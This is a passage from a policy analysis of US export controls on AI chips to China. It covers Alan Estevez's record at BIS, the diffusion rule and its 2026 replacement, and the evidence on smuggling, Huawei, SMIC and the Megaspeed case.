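Critics also say that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry faster. Estevez answers that China had already decided to do so. In 2015, seven years before the first chip rule, it published Made in China 2025, its plan to lead in advanced manufacturing. He also noted that China came to dominate the electric vehicle industry even though the United States had no export controls on it. He told CSIS that if Beijing was going to spend the money, he would rather it went on semiconductors than on the guidance system of a missile.

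The dates show that China wanted independence, but not how quickly it would have achieved it. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies mostly bought from Nvidia despite the plan, because its chips were better. The controls took that choice away and gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. Estevez conceded that the controls "probably" confirmed to Beijing that it was on the right path. He still insisted that they did not speed China up, and said that this was also what he read "in other rooms," apparently meaning in classified reports, which outsiders can't check.

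### A rule for the next administration

John Neuffer, the head of the SIA, complained that BIS had "rushed" the rule "out the door days before a presidential transition" without meaningful input from industry. BIS had issued it as an interim final rule, which becomes law before the public comments on it. Companies could comment until May 15, 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), and had to start complying the same day.

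Estevez gave two reasons at CSIS. New officials can lose months learning whom to ask and how to issue a rule, so he wanted to leave them no unfinished business. The 120 days before compliance also gave them "plenty of time to make adjustments." The second reason turned out to be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the first, because a worldwide licensing scheme that his successors had four months to accept, rewrite or drop was itself unfinished business.

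Estevez has since become less enthusiastic about the rule. "I wasn't a big fan of some of the factors in that rule," he told The Wire China in June 2026, without saying which. He still thought it laid out a good method, and that asking foreign data centers for security in exchange for chips was good policy.

### Non-enforcement and the Gulf deals

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The agency promised to repeal the rule formally and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). On the same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls. The Trump administration thus shared the fear of losing customers to Huawei, but chose to deter them from switching by threatening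 enforcement.

Trump was touring the Gulf that week. He and the UAE's president announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Under the diffusion rule, the UAE's basic cap would have been equivalent to about 50,000 H100s over three years. Licenses followed slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company's allowance was still well above the rule's basic cap for an entire country. The administration eased licensing for the UAE further in July 2026.

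Estevez does not object to the volume of chips sold to the Gulf. He told The Wire China that he saw no problem with the sales if the agreements contained rules on physical security, cybersecurity and remote access. He also said that chips were probably not the Gulf states' first concern, since Iran seemed to be targeting data centers.

Meanwhile the diffusion rule was still on the books. It had absorbed a November 2023 requirement for a license to ship advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For a year it was unclear whether that requirement still applied, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was not enforcing the new rule. BIS (2026) confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it did. The non-enforcement policy had never covered sales to companies with Chinese parents, wherever they were. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to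 D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says that this closed an ambiguity the rollback had created.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, including the caps and the controls on model weights. The same document imposed new controls that took effect that day, though some press reports called them a proposal.

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule came days after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of passing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

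BIS also dealt with remote access, which Estevez had in June called "a riskier issue" than smuggling. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by dividing a large Chinese customer among several buildings. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

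| | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needing licenses | Whole world, 18 allies largely exempt | Embargoed countries, some others from the 2023 rule, and five new ones |
| National caps | About 50,000 H100s in the middle group | None |
| Small orders | Up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license | No exemption |
| American cloud companies | Verified status and limits by region | Exempt in the five new countries, with monthly reports |
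| Chinese remote access | Conditions on verified operators | License above about 760 H100s |
| Closed model weights | License above 10^26 operations | No control |

Gayed celebrates the new rule as deregulation, and it is for countries such as Poland and India, which lost their caps and got no new license requirement. But a Malaysian bank that could have bought 1,000 H100s without a license under the diffusion rule now needs one to buy a single chip. An American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need a license. Non-American cloud companies in the five countries have good reason to complain. Nvidia has less reason than before, because it can sell to the American companies instead.

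The rule is closer to Estevez's approach than its repeal of his last major rule suggests. It keeps the idea that the United States should control who uses a chip after the sale, and it goes further than he did on remote access. It drops the arrangement that let foreign governments and operators get more chips by accepting American security standards. They now face mainly the threat of punishment, since countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and stricter licensing.

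Washington also made the rule in a new way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Under Estevez, the bureau also took direction from the White House but wrote its own rules.

Southeast Asian governments reacted cautiously. Singapore defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the effect on its data centers, while a Thai vice minister promised to look more closely at companies that might pass chips on to China. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February to get a license.

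## Congressional critics and the evidence on whether the controls worked

The China hawks in Congress mostly approved of the chip rules but objected to how BIS applied them. The leading critics were two House Republicans, Michael McCaul, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired a select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In late 2023 they bypassed Estevez and wrote to Jake Sullivan. In the letter, which appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce’s Export Control Failures*, they argued that the problem for national security was the bureaucracy's handling of export controls, not the controls themselves.

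### Too many licenses, too few penalties

The critics' main example was SMIC, China's leading foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, but the presumption of denial covered only its most advanced line, SMIC South. McCaul (2024) pointed out in a letter to Estevez that BIS could refuse to license a machine for SMIC South and then license the same machine for a plant physically connected to it. BIS relied on SMIC to obey the license terms, but Beijing can legally order a Chinese company to break them, and BIS had almost no way to check whether SMIC was complying.

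McCaul applied this argument to two plants of a single company. It is a good argument, and much the same as Estevez's own case for countrywide controls.

McCaul's figures are weaker evidence. He wrote that over six months BIS had approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC and denied fewer than 1 percent of licenses. His committee had released those data in October 2021, six months before Estevez took office. The $40 billion also measures what BIS approved, which can be far more than SMIC bought. SMIC's revenue for all of 2021 was about $5.4 billion.

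The two chairmen also accused BIS of ignoring its own 60-day deadline for moving companies from its warning list to the Entity List. In August 2023, BIS instead removed 27 entities from the warning list after an average of 728 days. The comparison is unfair because the deadline was only ten months old at the time. BIS said it removed the companies because it had finally been able to check them, which was the purpose of the deadline. But a successful check offers little reassurance if several of them supplied the Chinese military, as the chairmen wrote.

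In September 2023, ten House Republicans sent Estevez a letter with seven demands (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They wanted BIS to revoke every license for SMIC and Huawei, deny SMIC equipment even for making older chips, and pursue criminal charges against executives of both companies. They also wanted sanctions to block both companies' assets. These demands went well beyond the October 2022 rule, which deliberately did not restrict China's production of ordinary chips.

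### Estevez's defense

At CNAS in October 2022, Estevez said he had heard that BIS approved 95 percent of licenses for China, but that "the reality is closer to 67%." The higher figure leaves out applications that BIS sends back with questions, and companies usually drop those. If both figures describe the same applications, BIS approved 67 of every 100, sent back nearly 30 and formally denied three or four.

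So a third of the applications failed, although BIS rarely refused one outright. Neither percentage shows whether the approved items helped an advanced production line. Answering that would require knowing what BIS licensed for each SMIC plant and where the equipment is now.

Estevez also said he needed more than a news article before he listed a company. He said that if there was enough smoke, his staff would "start digging until there's fire." The hawks thought there was already enough evidence to list more companies.

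### Did the controls hold back Chinese chipmaking?

In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometer process, well past the 14-nanometer level at which the American tool restrictions begin. McCaul called SMIC's progress a "smoking gun." He argued that if companies had followed their licenses strictly, SMIC South would have lacked the American tools and parts it needed.

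At a hearing in March 2024 he asked Estevez whether SMIC had broken the rules. "Potentially, yes," Estevez answered, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*. Estevez was expressing a suspicion, not an official finding, and he would not say whether BIS was investigating. Bloomberg Law's *SMIC ‘Potentially’ Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says* (2024) also quotes him as saying "We'll assume that it was SMIC" that made the Huawei chip.

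Estevez added that SMIC had obtained its tools before BIS updated the controls in October 2023. SMIC seems to have had some of them even before the first rule, because in July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, reported finding a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. The Mate 60 therefore shows that the controls failed to take away an ability SMIC already had, but not that SMIC gained it in spite of them. SMIC may still have broken the law, because making chips for Huawei with American tools can require a license even if the foundry bought the tools legally.

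At CSIS in January 2025, a Reuters reporter suggested in a question that Huawei had only grown stronger. Estevez replied that a 7-nanometer chip in a phone was not a national security concern in itself. McCaul, who had called such chips the "gateway" to AI, was closer to the truth, since Huawei's AI chips can use the same process.

The number of AI chips China can make matters more than whether it can make one at all. At the hearing, Estevez predicted that SMIC's wasteful process would get worse as its machines aged: "Those tools will ossify over time, and that process will be degraded." Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing one person in touch with Huawei's suppliers, reported that SMIC was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, and that only 20 percent of the chips on them worked. According to the same source, the bottleneck was equipment under American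 export controls.

Even with these numbers, China could make a lot of AI processors. A wafer holds perhaps 70 processors of the size used in AI chips, so 20,000 wafers a month would still yield more than 3 million working processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. In practice, some of those wafers are used for Huawei's phone chips, and AI chips also need the high-bandwidth memory that BIS restricted in December 2024.

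Huawei had also obtained AI processors from Taiwan. In October 2024 TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI chip, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Allen told Estevez he had heard that TSMC made the large majority of all 910Bs, and he took this as evidence that the equipment controls had held SMIC back. That seems right, but it also means the chip controls had failed badly at the world's most important foundry.

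BIS responded on January 15, 2025, with a foundry due diligence rule. It presumes that a chip made at 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip unless it comes from a designer that BIS trusts, or a trusted manufacturer or packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the switches that do the computing. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A foundry can estimate the number from the chip's area and its own manufacturing process, so it no longer has to rely on the customer's description of the chip. The rule came late. Citing government officials, Allen wrote that March that Huawei already had more than 2 million of the TSMC processors.

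This stockpile makes Huawei's production figures hard to interpret. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Kessler's figure is a forecast and Huawei's is a target, and each 910C contains two processors, which may have come from the TSMC stock. A count of working AI chips with processors that SMIC made itself would settle the question. If that number keeps rising, Estevez was wrong about the tools. So far the evidence suggests that the controls have limited the number of advanced chips China makes more than they have limited what its engineers can design and produce.

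### Did they hold back Chinese AI?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that could compete with some of the best American ones. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, as the A800 was of the A100. Nvidia sold many H800s in China before BIS restricted them.

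Critics of the controls concluded that good engineers could make up for worse chips. Supporters replied that DeepSeek's V3 resulted from the mistake in the 2022 rule, and that the controls would have more effect as those chips aged. They could also point out that DeepSeek's chief executive had called the controls his company's biggest challenge.

The supporters are right about V3. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, so the model is weak evidence of what a Chinese developer could do without good chips. But this defense gets weaker each year, because BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023. The chief executive's remark is also less decisive than it sounds, because leading American developers want more chips too, and a company can sometimes work around even its biggest constraint.

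Estevez told The Wire China in June 2026 that BIS had never expected a huge gap between the United States and China, and that "our goal was to sustain as big a gap as we could." Chinese developers had to link more chips of lower quality, which used more power and cost more. In April, Huawei had announced that DeepSeek's latest model could run on its Ascend chips. Estevez thought this mainly concerned inference, or running a finished model, and that training was a different matter. Some reports suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model on restricted Nvidia chips.

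The gap between Chinese and American AI companies seemed fairly small by then. The magazine's interviewer told Estevez that Chinese companies were about even with their American rivals by some metrics, and were not years behind even if the gap had widened recently. Estevez did not dispute this, though it was a journalist's summary rather than a measurement.

Whether a small gap between US and Chinese models counts against the controls depends on which chips the Chinese models needed. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites Chinese financing filings indicating that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. If China's best models depend on such chips, the gap might be much wider with BIS enforcing its rules. If developers trained them on Huawei's chips, the controls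 are close to the point at which Estevez would drop them. Finding out would require knowing what hardware each model was trained on and for how long.

Comparing the best models can also hide a shortage of chips. A developer can use most of its chips to train one excellent model and have too few left to serve many customers or run many experiments. For an army that wants AI in thousands of systems at once, having enough chips could matter more than having the best model.

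### How much gets through?

Estevez doesn't think smuggling gives China the volume of chips it needs, describing it to The Wire China as "a little drip here, a little drip there." He considered remote access the bigger risk. McCaul and Gallagher had asked BIS to require licenses for cloud computing in 2023, three years before BIS took a similar step in the November 2026 rule.

Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, estimated that November that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The cases he describes include large numbers of chips:

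| | Chips | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| H200s sold to mainland China since December 2025 | About 40,000 | Grunewald's estimate |
| Nvidia chips imported by Megaspeed, 2023 to November 2025 | At least 136,000 | Press report |
| Banned chips moved into China in deals that a former Megaspeed executive allegedly helped arrange | About 240,000 | Two anonymous sources; may overlap with the row above |

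The last figure, if it is right, is larger than Kessler's forecast for Huawei's entire output in 2025. Grunewald also describes a case in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has a few hundred megawatts.

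These cases make a large share plausible, but they can't be added up to reach "almost half". Calculating a share of China's total also requires estimating how many chips it imported legally and how many it made itself, then converting all of them to a common measure of computing power. There are no published sales figures for smuggled chips, and some rented chips may appear in more than one report. The combined figure also doesn't separate smuggling from renting, so Estevez could still be right that renting is the bigger problem.

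A high share of smuggled and rented chips would also be partly a sign that the controls worked. If these chips provide nearly half of China's computing power, legal imports and Chinese factories provide only slightly more than half. This would mean that the controls had created a real shortage and that Chinese companies had worked hard to get around it. Better records of where Nvidia's chips are, together with the customer lists of data centers in Southeast Asia, would do most to settle the matter.

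### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. It placed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. US officials suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

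In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000 or so. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, without giving a number. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, said the company had "counted every one." But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Any chips still missing are not necessarily in China, but Nvidia could strengthen its case by publishing the second count.

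BIS opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, when Estevez was still in charge. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), BIS asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). As of November 11, 2026, nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

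BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported that one of them was a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that BIS did not claim in the listing that a diversion had occurred. Megaspeed had already hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

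The listing came 17 months after the inspection. *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, for the delay. Nvidia says it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed. On December 1, Huang answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. But in his prepared statement, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

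Two days later, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a broader accusation. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the CBS report's claim that dozens of Commerce investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025 and that frustrated investigators began taking their cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," said one former official. This remains an allegation, and in their joint statement the two departments had credited Lutnick's department with "excellent work" and counted 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. Both accounts could be true, since some of those prosecutions may have started with cases that Commerce investigators took elsewhere.

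The Megaspeed case gives McCaul's old complaint some support, because BIS can list a company over a serious risk without first proving a violation. It is hard to say whether Estevez should have listed Megaspeed in 2024 without knowing what his investigators had found by then. A listing can also warn a suspect before agents have gathered their evidence. Megaspeed knew it was under investigation after the June 2025 inspection, so that reason for waiting mostly no longer applied.
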